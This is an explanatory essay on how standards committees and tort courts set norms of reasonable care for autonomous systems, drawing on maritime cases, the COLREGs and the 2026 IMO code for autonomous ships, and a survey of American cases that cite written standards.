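# Standards Bodies and Courts as Sources of Behavioural Norms for AI

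## How committees and courts decide what is reasonable

Standards bodies and courts both set norms for autonomous systems, which are machines and software that act without a person directing each step, such as self-driving cars, self-steering ships and chatbots. Standards bodies are organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees publish technical standards that set requirements, test methods or procedures for products or organisations. Committees write these standards in advance, sometimes for products that nobody has built yet. Courts set norms through tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. After an injury, a court decides whether a particular defendant took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person or firm would have taken given what they could have known at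 the time.

Companies may ignore a technical standard unless a law or a condition of membership makes it binding (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*). Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and that is cited in the EU's Official Journal. American tort courts mostly treat a standard as evidence to weigh with everything else.

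### From proposal to published standard

The latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first to give ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a single set of procedures.

The members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote in a joint committee. In each committee, a national body chooses either to participate, which obliges it to vote, or only to observe and comment. Companies have no vote, but their engineers can help draft standards if a national body appoints them to a working group, where they act as individual experts and do not represent the country that sent them. Non-profit organisations, including manufacturers' associations and user groups, can obtain a liaison status that lets them comment or help with drafting, but not vote.

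Dues from the national bodies cover most of the cost of running the two Geneva offices. The host's national body or voluntary sponsors pay for meeting facilities, and hosts may not charge a participation fee. The experts' travel and working time probably cost more, and their employers pay for most of it.

Work on a standard begins with a proposal, ideally with a first draft attached. The committee's participating members normally have twelve weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of the countries in favour must promise to provide experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. A no vote counts only if the country gives a reason.

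The working group then writes until its members agree on a text. The full committee usually has eight weeks to comment on the draft, and it has to respond to every comment. Several drafts may follow before the chair finds that the members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The phrase matters because the committee's own leadership decides, case by case, whose interests count as concerned. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

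After that the draft goes to all the national bodies, including those that took no part in the committee, for a twelve-week ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only participating members vote, a draft with 70% approval meets the first condition but fails the second, because 30% of the votes are against it. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it can send the revised text to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds, and at that point the technical content can no longer change. A project that fails to reach this last stage within 36 months lapses, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year.

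These ballots measure agreement, which is not quite the same as evidence of safety. Voters must give technical reasons for opposing a draft but not for supporting it. A committee can use a separate Technical Report to explain why it chose a requirement, but the report must not contain requirements.

The committee must confirm, revise or withdraw a standard's first edition within five years. Each later confirmation can last up to twelve years, and the committee can confirm a standard any number of times. It can also start a revision sooner, and for AI standards it would usually have to.

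Standards vary a great deal in what they specify. *Types of standards*, from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), defines several types, which a hypothetical delivery robot can illustrate. A terminology standard would define words such as "obstacle". A testing standard would describe how to push a child-sized dummy into the robot's path and measure the stopping distance. A product standard could add a performance threshold, such as stopping within half a metre, which is the only requirement in this example that fixes how the robot must behave. A process standard, in the sense most common in AI governance, would tell the manufacturer to look for hazards, put someone in charge of them and keep records, but a manufacturer could do all of this and still sell a robot that stops too late.

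### From injury to verdict

The usual tort claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. In the United States, negligence law is mainly state law developed by judges, so its details vary by state. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out the elements of the claim, each of which the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove is more likely than not true.

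The plaintiff must first establish that the defendant owed a duty of care. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and this is rarely disputed, because modern courts recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. Some exceptions could matter for AI. For example, a defendant usually has no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless it has a custodial relationship with that person or has increased the danger.

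Breach is the central issue in the case, and a jury ordinarily decides it. The same standard applies to everyone in a similar position. According to Choi, neither a hobbyist nor a paid expert developing AI could plead ignorance of a commonly used safety technique, but the law would not expect either to have adopted new research that practitioners were not yet using.

Causation, also normally a jury matter, has two parts. First, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is easy when a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier, and harder when the developer argues that the missing safeguard would have made no difference. Second, the defendant must have been able to foresee harm of this general kind. Choi doubts that developers could escape liability by blaming a model's unpredictability, since releasing a volatile system without proper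 controls is itself the careless act.

Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered damage, typically bodily injury or harm to property. Without it, even a reckless release does not support a negligence claim. If the plaintiff succeeds, the jury normally sets the compensation, and in bad cases it can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The parties bear the cost of litigation, and most viable claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. That leaves few rulings for others to learn from. Judges give reasons, mostly on appeal, but juries usually don't, so other developers may learn from a verdict that certain conduct was unreasonable without learning what would have been enough.

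### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal maritime appeal. On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, at a Manhattan pier. Soon afterwards it and five other barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near its bottom, and the barge sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon, 21 hours before the accident.

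Was the barge's owner partly to blame for his absence? Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions on missing bargees and found no general rule in them. He explained why there could be none: the owner's duty depends on how likely the barge is to break away, how much harm would follow, and how burdensome the precaution is. He then put this into algebra. With B for the burden, P for the probability and L for the loss, a defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution when

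B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and the court ruled narrowly. It held that in a crowded wartime harbour, with barges constantly moving in and out, it was fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, but none of the damage from the collision. The ruling came three years after the accident, about as long as ISO/IEC give a committee to bring a standard to its final ballot.

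In an invented example, a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million a year and guard against an accident that would cause a loss (L) of $50 million. The probability of the accident (P), judged beforehand, is 2% a year. P × L is then $1 million, less than the $2 million burden, so reasonable care does not require the safeguard. It would if the probability were above 4%. Who estimates P and when is therefore important, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

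The example assumes that the safeguard removes the risk completely, which few safeguards do. If this one only halved the probability, from 2% to 1%, it would save an expected $500,000 a year, and its cost should be compared with that figure. Juries usually don't see the formula. They are told to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula is best read as one account of what a sensible answer involves.

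Courts make much the same comparison in product cases when a plaintiff claims a design defect, though the claim is, at least officially, about the product rather than its makers' conduct. Depending on the state, the plaintiff usually shows either that a safer design was feasible or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. American courts first developed this branch of law as strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays even if it was careful. Choi argues that notions of reasonableness have since taken over most of it, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state. Asking whether a safer design was worth its cost means weighing B, P and L again, this time for the design. A plaintiff who sues over software may also have to persuade the court that software is a product. According to van der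 Merwe and colleagues, courts in the few cases decided by 2024 had most often held that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object.

### Custom, statutes and federal law

When a jury has to decide what was reasonable, either side often points first to custom, meaning what an industry ordinarily does, whether or not anyone has written it down. In American negligence law, custom is evidence but does not usually settle the matter. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. Hand's survey in *Carroll Towing* included an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner who had left her unattended in Provincetown Harbor, even though that was the custom there. Yet in the same case the Second Circuit left open whether custom might control the question of bargees staying aboard at night. For doctors and lawyers, however, professional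 custom generally is the standard of care. Choi thinks this approach might also suit AI developers while their methods are still changing fast, because it leaves room for competing schools of practice. The worry is that a whole field can be careless together, although Choi expects that courts would still catch plainly unacceptable practices.

Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute, such as a traffic law, can itself establish a lack of reasonable care. The statute must be meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. A firm that has complied with every regulation can still be found negligent, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

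Preemption occurs when US federal law displaces state law, including tort claims. A preempted claim fails no matter how careless the defendant was, and the jury never considers what reasonable care required.

### Rules made beforehand and judgments made afterwards

Lawyers also use the word "standard" for an open-ended test, which can cause confusion. Hurwitz and Lu remark that the "reasonable person standard" is a standard in this sense. It contains no measurements or test method. When legal theorists contrast rules with standards, a technical standard that requires a robot to stop within half a metre counts as a rule.

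In a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by whether the law gets its content before people act or after. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to investigate the problem and settle the answer in advance. A standard, meaning an open-ended test, is easier to write but harder to use, since everyone who wants to comply has to guess what it requires and a court has to work out the answer in each dispute. A rule therefore makes more sense for a situation that recurs thousands of times in much the same form. If the situation is rare, or different every time, most of the effort of writing a rule would be wasted.

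By this reasoning, a rule works well for deciding how far from a pedestrian a self-driving car should brake, but less well for deciding what a chatbot should say to a particular distressed user. Fast technical change weakens the case for rules even where situations recur, because a committee may have to rewrite a rule before it has been used enough to justify the work of writing it.

The economist Steven Shavell compared tort liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

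Liability tends to make better use of knowledge than regulation does, because a firm that expects to pay for the accidents it causes will use what it knows about its own product, including things that no regulator could find out. But the strength of this incentive depends on how much the firm expects to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $800,000 a year and would remove a 2% annual risk of a $50 million loss. P × L is $1 million, so reasonable care requires the safeguard. But a firm with only $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $400,000 and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. A rich firm would also save money by leaving it out if the victims had only an even chance of suing, because its expected payment would then be $500,000. A requirement enforced before any accident does not have this weakness.

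Running costs, by contrast, favour tort over regulation, because a regulator has to write rules and check on everyone, while courts act only after someone is hurt. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the US National Academies, therefore favours tort for very improbable events. But some of the most feared AI accidents are both improbable and enormous, and a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns. Shavell's factors conflict for these accidents, and it seems right to give more weight to the inability to pay, because low running costs don't make up for a failure to deter.

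van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar view of advanced AI in the United States. If they had to choose, they would choose regulation. Tort claims against developers face difficulties of proof that fit Shavell's point about suits: a person whose bank password a criminal has stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that AI was involved. They still want tort to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards, partly because courts can judge new precautions case by case when regulators fall behind, and partly because an industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency.

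Standards committees only partly fit this comparison. Shavell's regulator is a public authority that lacks information, whereas a committee can draw on engineers who work for the regulated firms. That should make the committee better informed, but it may also make it less independent. A committee also cannot enforce what it writes, and its members' inside knowledge is less useful when there is little to know yet. Hurwitz and Lu say that standards have more often become legally important late in a technology's life, after experience with safety problems, though they call this an intuition and have not tested it. Committees are writing AI standards early, before accidents have shown which precautions work.

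Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best for society. A minimum safety requirement applies even to firms that could not pay damages or would probably never be sued, and liability gives a firm with an unusually dangerous product a reason to do more than the minimum. With liability in place, the requirement can also be less strict than it would need to be on its own, which spares low-risk firms from precautions that are not worth their cost.

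## Ships: the tugboat radios of 1928 and the 2026 code for autonomous vessels

Shipping has long had both kinds of norm. Governments agree in advance on rules for avoiding collisions, and admiralty courts judge afterwards whether owners and masters were careful enough. American admiralty judges usually sit without a jury and give written reasons. *The T.J. Hooper*, the classic American authority on custom, is an admiralty case about a safety device that was spreading through an industry but had not reached everyone.

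### The storm of March 1928

On 7 March 1928 six tugs left the Virginia Capes heading north, each towing three barges of coal. Two of the tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, belonged to one company. They passed Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on the way to New York, at about midnight on 8 March. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found that nothing in the weather up to then should have worried a careful master. The barometer was steady, and the only troubling sign was a ring around the moon. By the next afternoon both tows were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, the tugs took off the crews, and both barges sank on 10 March.

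One barge was carrying too much coal, and her master had protested about it before she sailed. The other was leaking at least a foot of water a day, although the barge owner's own expert put the limit for going to sea at five inches. The barge owner therefore had to compensate the owners of the coal. Whether the tugs' owner should also pay was harder to decide.

The other four tugs had all gone into the breakwater on 8 March, and three of their masters explained why at the trial. Captain Miller of the *Mars* had heard a radio report at about noon that the wind was turning easterly and strengthening, and he disliked the look of the sky. Captain Curtis of the *Waltham* had relied mainly on three radio reports, but was also influenced by seeing two tugs go in ahead of him. Captain Powell of the *Menominee* had heard two reports and seen three tugs making for shelter. The fourth master did not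 testify, and Coxe left his motive to conjecture. Coxe concluded from the other three masters' evidence that none of their tugs would have stopped without the radio reports. His conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Curtis and Powell were partly following other tugs, but all three masters had heard a forecast before they decided.

The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no forecasts. Each carried its master's own radio set, but the *Hooper*'s was practically useless before the voyage began, and the *Montrose*'s was home-made and worked badly. The master of the *Montrose* admitted he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports, and the master of the *Hooper* said at first he quite likely would have. Plaintiffs rarely have such direct evidence that a missing precaution would have changed the outcome.

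On appeal, Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, valued the other masters' conduct for a different reason. They were impartial experts who had formed their opinion at the time and acted on it. The timing matters because the forecasts were much milder than the storm. The evening broadcast predicted winds becoming "fresh to strong", whereas the gale blew at 40 to 50 miles an hour for more than five hours. A judge who knew about the gale could easily have read too much into the forecast, but the other masters had taken an even weaker morning forecast seriously before anyone knew the gale was coming.

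No statute required the tugs to carry a receiver. Coxe noted that the federal radio law applied only to steamers carrying, or licensed to carry, fifty or more people, and exempted those sailing between places less than two hundred miles apart. Hand added that the law dealt with transmitters, which a ship uses to call for help, and not with receiving weather news. The plaintiffs therefore could not use negligence per se. Neither judge thought this gap in the statute excused the owner. Coxe held that the standard of seaworthiness, a ship's fitness for its voyage, changes as knowledge and equipment improve, whether or not the legislature acts.

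### Two accounts of the same custom

Coxe based the owner's duty on custom. Captain Powell, a witness for the tug owner, testified that 90% of the tugs working along the coast had radio sets and that he considered a radio necessary equipment. Coxe found that the use of radio amounted "almost to a universal practice" and concluded that the owner had to supply working sets.

Hand upheld the result but did not think coastal carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios. Only one company did so, and the others relied at most on their crews.

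The two judges counted different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever had bought it, and he acknowledged that many of the sets belonged to the masters. Hand counted owners who provided radios. If nine tugs in ten had a radio because their masters had brought one, both judges could be right. The choice of what to count determines whether this owner broke with custom or followed it, since nearly every owner left radios to the crew.

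Hand therefore had to ask whether following custom was enough. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so "Courts must in the end say what is required". He wrote that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

Hand's reasons for putting radios on the list anticipate the formula he wrote in *Carroll Towing* fifteen years later. A receiver was cheap, and reliable if someone maintained it. It brought in two official forecasts a day, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre once a storm arrived. Hand wrote in 1932 that an adequate set "can now be got at small cost", but the owner had made its decision by March 1928, when sets may have been more expensive or less dependable. Coxe was more careful about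 the date, finding that radio was already in wide use in March 1928.

The difference between the opinions matters to anyone deciding how much care to take. On Coxe's reasoning, a plaintiff must show that nearly everyone in the trade already takes the precaution, so an industry in which everyone is careless would escape liability. Hand's reasoning allows a firm to be held liable even if it does what all its competitors do.

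Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, objected that the famous rule was unnecessary. On the facts Coxe found, the tug owner had fallen below the custom of its own trade, and the appeal court could have decided the case on that ground alone. Epstein argues more broadly that custom should carry far more weight between parties who have a contract. A barge owner who wants a safer tow can pay for one, so customs that survive this bargaining are probably worth what they cost.

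Hand's opinion gives the objection some support. He found that some tugs had sets and some did not, and wrote that in such a case the court "need not pause", because it could say that the owners who had thought the device necessary were right. That was enough to decide the appeal, so his remark about precautions that nobody takes was unnecessary even on his own version of the facts.

Still, there are good answers to Epstein. Coxe's finding was a fragile basis for the judgment, because the 90% figure came from a single witness and showed little about what owners provided. If the court had treated the owners' custom as conclusive, the company might have escaped liability for leaving its captains to supply a vital instrument as a hobby. The bargaining argument is also weaker for the owners of the coal, who had contracts with the barges, not the tugs, and could have pressed for radios only through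 the barge owner. The rule may also be a good one even if the court did not strictly need it to decide the case.

Hand's narrower ground may prove more useful in cases against AI developers, because few safeguards are universal and many are used by some companies but not others. A plaintiff relying on *The T.J. Hooper* would not have to persuade a court to condemn the whole industry. But evidence like that of the three masters, showing that developers with the safeguard foresaw the danger and avoided it, would help a great deal.

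The case also set a more specific norm than "carry a radio". Both judges made the owner responsible for an effective set, where the practice had been to let each master decide whether to bring his own and keep it working. The tug owner and the barge owner shared the loss of the coal, and the barge owner recovered only half the value of its barges.

### Collision rules that leave room for judgment

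Rules for preventing collisions are much older than radio. The current ones are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs), a treaty that the United States applies by statute. Many are quite definite. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each must turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way, and the other must normally hold its course and speed.

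Rule 2 qualifies all of this. Under its first paragraph, obeying the other rules does not excuse a ship, its owner, its master or its crew from neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. The standard example is a ship at anchor. No steering rule requires a moving ship to keep clear of an anchored one, but any competent officer would, and a court would blame one who did not. The second paragraph requires mariners to take account of special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, that may make departing from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger.

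Under Rule 2, a master can be at fault for following the rules too literally as well as for breaking them. "Ordinary practice" brings custom into the written rule, but the reference to special circumstances lets a court demand more than custom does, which is close to Hand's view. Rule 2 also combines the two kinds of norm that Kaplow distinguished, with answers fixed in advance for everyday encounters and unusual ones left to the judgment of the officer on watch and, if things go wrong, of a court.

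### *The Pennsylvania* and the burden of proof

American law is especially strict about breaches of definite safety rules at sea. In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), a steamer ran into a sailing ship in dense Atlantic fog. The steamer was going too fast. The sailing ship was moving slowly and ringing a bell, although the regulations required a ship under way to sound a foghorn. Nobody could say whether the steamer's crew would have heard a horn in time.

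In an ordinary negligence case, that uncertainty would count against whoever blamed the sailing ship, but the Supreme Court reversed the burden of proof. A ship that has broken a statutory rule meant to prevent collisions must show that its breach "could not have been" a cause of the accident, not just that it probably was not. The sailing ship could not show this, and the Court divided the loss between the two ships.

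The rule remains part of American maritime law, though other law has reduced its effect. Since 1975 American courts have divided collision losses in proportion to fault instead of equally, so a ship that cannot disprove causation may pay only a small share. The United States never joined the 1910 convention that most other maritime countries follow, which abolished legal presumptions of fault in collision cases.

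In *Tokio Marine v. Flora MV* (2001), the Fifth Circuit limited the reversed burden of proof to breaches of rules that impose a clear legal duty, and excluded rules that call for judgment about the circumstances. Sounding the wrong signal would therefore reverse the burden, but a breach of Rule 2 often would not.

This gives the designer of an autonomous ship an incentive to follow the steering rules too rigidly. If the software breaks a definite steering rule, the violation is clear and probably recorded with a time stamp, and the owner must then prove that it did not cause the collision or that Rule 2 justified the departure. Keeping to the steering rules when a good seaman would have departed from them is also a fault, but it is harder to prove. A cautious legal department might well prefer software that keeps to the rules, even if software that sometimes departs from them would have fewer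 collisions.

### Turning Rule 2 into software

Before a computer can steer a ship according to "the ordinary practice of seamen", the phrase used in Rule 2, somebody has to turn that phrase into quantities the computer can calculate. Risk of collision has to be quantified even earlier, because the steering rules for crossing ships apply only where that risk exists.

The usual calculation finds how close two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. Let the other ship be x miles east and y miles north of one's own, and let u and w be its eastward and northward speeds relative to one's own ship. The time until they are closest is

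t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

and the distance between them at that moment is

d = √((x + ut)² + (y + wt)²)

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north is heading west at the same speed. Relative to the autonomous ship, the other is moving 12 knots west and 12 knots south, so u and w are both −12. Then t is 84/288 of an hour, or 17.5 minutes, and d is about 0.7 miles. If the programmer has set the limit at one mile, this counts as a risk of collision, and the autonomous ship must give way because the other vessel is on its starboard side. If the limit is half a mile, it can carry on and pass ahead. The COLREGs don't specify a limit. A sensible one would depend on the size of the ships, the visibility, the accuracy of the sensors and how crowded the water is. An experienced officer weighs all of these without writing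 anything down.

Programmers then have to turn good seamanship into a list of further requirements. The software needs to recognise an anchored ship and keep clear of it, slow down in fog, give a cluster of fishing boats more room than the minimum, and allow for a vessel that is behaving oddly. Programmers can collect such practices from court decisions, textbooks and experienced masters. A learning system could also infer what seamen ordinarily do from the recorded tracks of real ships. But the tracks do not show why a master turned, and they include many bad habits that happened not to cause accidents. A system trained on them would learn the customs of the trade, including any ways in which the trade had lagged.

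The permission to depart from the rules is harder still. One approach is to have the software simulate many possible manoeuvres and give each a cost:

cost = a × R + b × V

Here R is the estimated probability of a collision, V is 1 if the manoeuvre breaks a steering rule and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights that the programmer chooses. The software will break a rule whenever doing so reduces the probability of a collision by more than b/a. With a set at 1,000 and b at 50, it breaks a rule for any reduction greater than five percentage points. With b set extremely high, it never breaks a steering rule, even when Rule 2 requires it to do so to avoid a collision.

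Even a well-chosen ratio misses part of the rule, which allows a departure only when it is necessary and the danger is immediate. A ship with twenty minutes to act can usually avoid the danger without breaking a rule. The programmer could therefore let the software consider breaking a rule only when no lawful manoeuvre keeps the risk below some level, but would then have to choose that level too. The software must also predict what the other ship will do, because two ships that both depart from the rules may turn towards each other, which the steering rules exist largely to prevent.

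An engineer who sets any of these numbers is deciding in advance what reasonable care requires. A court that later considers what good seamanship required might disagree with the engineer's choice, and it would know how the encounter ended.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so governments can apply it, adapt it or ignore it. The binding treaties, including the COLREGs and the general safety convention known as SOLAS, still apply to these ships (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

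The part of the Code about particular functions, such as navigation and fire protection, is goal-based. Each chapter has a broad goal, functional requirements that serve it, and "expected performances" for judging whether a ship meets those requirements. The goal of the navigation chapter is safe navigation, and one of its requirements is that the navigation system be able to follow the COLREGs to prevent collisions. The expected performances are that the system bases changes of course or speed on an assessment of the risk, makes them in good time and within safe operating limits, and does not create another intolerable risk by making them.

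The chapter gives programmers no minimum passing distance and no weight for breaking a steering rule, and its word "timely" is about as open as the original rules. IMO deliberately left the chapter open because it wanted the Code to be neutral between technologies and to avoid obstructing new ones. A fixed distance that suits a small coastal freighter in daylight could be dangerous for a large tanker in fog.

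The details are settled in an approval process for each ship. The company seeking approval describes how and where the ship will operate, including the limits of weather, traffic and communications within which it can operate safely. The company must also define fallback states for the ship to enter when it goes outside those limits. It then carries out a risk assessment, for which the Code refers to technical standards such as IEC 61508 on the safety of electronic systems. It agrees the criteria for evaluation with the government whose flag the ship flies, known as the flag state. The overall test is whether the ship achieves the safety "expected of a conventional ship". In practice, the company and the flag state will decide what counts as timely, and the answer may differ between flag states.

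Like Coxe's reasoning, the benchmark takes the existing fleet as the measure of adequate care. This is a natural starting point, but it could become too low if autonomous systems prove able to see and react better than human crews. A court following Hand could demand more than the benchmark requires.

The Code requires every autonomous ship to have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master must be on board if anyone else is, and can otherwise work from a remote operations centre ashore. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment, and a new one needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The navigation system cannot use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The controls for overriding the system must be simple, work independently of it and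 take effect immediately.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a critique based on an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) argued that this requirement for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of autonomy, and doubted that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because under the adopted text a function is autonomous if it can determine its own actions without human intervention under specified conditions. It can do this while a person keeps the power to interrupt it. Friedman also read the draft as requiring a minimum crew on board, but the final Code lets the flag state's manning document assign roles to remote operators.

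Taking over may still be difficult in practice. Under the Code, crews and remote operators should always be able and prepared to do so, but the Code also provides for centres that run several ships and for screens that sort alarms by ship. Someone who has been watching four quiet ships may need several minutes to understand what one of them is doing, and the whole encounter in the crossing example above lasts 17.5 minutes. If the master is legally responsible but cannot realistically intervene, the rule establishes who is to blame but does not make the ship safer.

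The Code also leaves open who should pay for an accident. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that one delegation wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention it. National courts will have to work out what the master's responsibility means when software made the decision. In American courts, a breach of the COLREGs could trigger the rule of *The Pennsylvania*, while a breach of the voluntary Code alone probably could not. Plaintiffs could still use the Code as evidence of what reasonable care requires. They may also use the ship's records, since under the Code operators should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

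### From voluntary code to binding law

The committee has agreed to an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from real voyages before it makes the Code binding. Few crewless ships are in service. Japan, for instance, reported trials with four vessels and two remote centres. The Code has therefore come before the accidents that usually shape safety rules, and the phase is meant to provide some of the missing experience.

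The phase has started slowly. According to IMO, the working group had no time in May to discuss how to run it, and the committee deferred the discussion to its next session. The committee will then have to design a reporting form and decide what data to collect and where to store them. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea has asked for strict deadlines. Other participants have warned against burdening operators with reports, and developing countries have pointed out that they lack the staff to supervise autonomous ships.

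The session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of early December there is no decision on the framework.

IMO then plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. The classification society DNV points out in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that governments can adopt the mandatory code without completing the experience-building phase. If the schedule slips, governments will be tempted to keep the adoption date and gather less evidence, although some delegations have already said that the quality of the rules should come before the 2030 target.

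### Classification societies

Classification societies such as DNV will do much of the detailed checking. These are private organisations that write technical rules for building and maintaining ships, inspect ships against those rules and issue certificates. Insurers and cargo owners rely on the certificates, but shipowners and shipyards pay for the inspections and can switch to another society. Many governments also authorise the societies to issue official safety certificates on their behalf, and the MASS Code allows this for autonomous ships.

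The societies also contributed to the Code. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the societies' international association, IACS, proposed mostly small corrections to the draft. IACS also submitted its own suggestions for the certificates that its members may one day issue. It has useful expertise and an interest in the outcome, a combination that raises the question of capture in AI standards too. The societies are subject to some public supervision. According to DNV, IMO auditors check their construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers against IMO's goals. The rules of all twelve IACS members passed the latest audit.

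Courts have mostly protected the societies from claims. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the owner of a sunken cruise ship sought $264 million from the society that had certified it. The Second Circuit rejected the claim, holding that an owner cannot treat the certificate as a guarantee of seaworthiness, since the owner has the duty to keep the ship seaworthy. It also noted that the society's fee had been only $85,000. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a society's surveyor had let a damaged ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. The judges feared that such a duty would add another layer of insurance and upset the way international rules divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners.

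The protection has limits. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit held a Japanese classification society liable to a ship's buyer who had relied on its inaccurate certificate, because the society knew that the sale depended on it. France's highest court went further in 2012 and upheld the Italian society RINA's liability for the oil spill from the tanker *Erika*. But a person hurt by a certified autonomous ship would usually have a better chance suing the owner than the society, at least in American and English courts. The certificate the owner needed to go to sea might be of limited help in defending such a suit.

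## What courts do with a written standard: 107 American cases

*The T.J. Hooper* concerned an unwritten custom. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 reported cases and found that American courts treat written standards in much the same way. A defendant almost never wins just by having complied with a standard, and a plaintiff rarely wins just by showing that the defendant broke one. Many of the cases they discuss involve ordinary equipment such as ladders and forklifts, and Hurwitz and Lu use these cases to predict how courts will treat standards for AI.

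### The sample and ChatGPT's part in the article

Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a commercial database of legal decisions, for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability". They also searched for the names of standards bodies alongside terms from product cases, such as "feasible alternative design". They then reviewed the results by hand and kept the cases in which the court discussed standards in some depth. They say the collection is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical analysis, and is more useful for showing which questions recur than for settling them.

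Reported decisions are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because no judge writes an opinion when a company that has plainly broken a standard settles. Standards may therefore decide more disputes than these cases suggest. The article gives no counts for "almost never" and "rarely", so its main finding is an informed reading of the cases rather than a measurement.

Hurwitz and Lu disclose that after summarising the cases and outlining the survey and the part on AI liability, they gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of both parts for them to revise. Their checks included asking the model whether it had made anything up, and telling it that at least one citation was wrong and asking it to find an example. At least one error remains, in a footnote that merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into a single decision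 by a Michigan court. The main finding doesn't depend on that footnote and agrees with what American textbooks have long taught about custom and regulations. Hurwitz and Lu have also published their dataset, so others can check the rest.

### What a standard can prove

The most common use of a standard is to show breach of duty or a defect. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let the jury consider ISO standards, partly because it trusted how ISO develops them. But it would not tell the jurors that violating a standard was automatically a breach of duty, although it might have told them that about a safety statute.

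Standards can also help a jury judge a warning. In *Anderson v. Hedstrom* (1999), a manufacturer said it had followed the industry standard, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the standards body ASTM took different approaches to warning design. The federal court in New York found a genuine dispute about which approach was the better benchmark and left it for trial. AI companies may face this problem often, since several bodies are writing overlapping standards.

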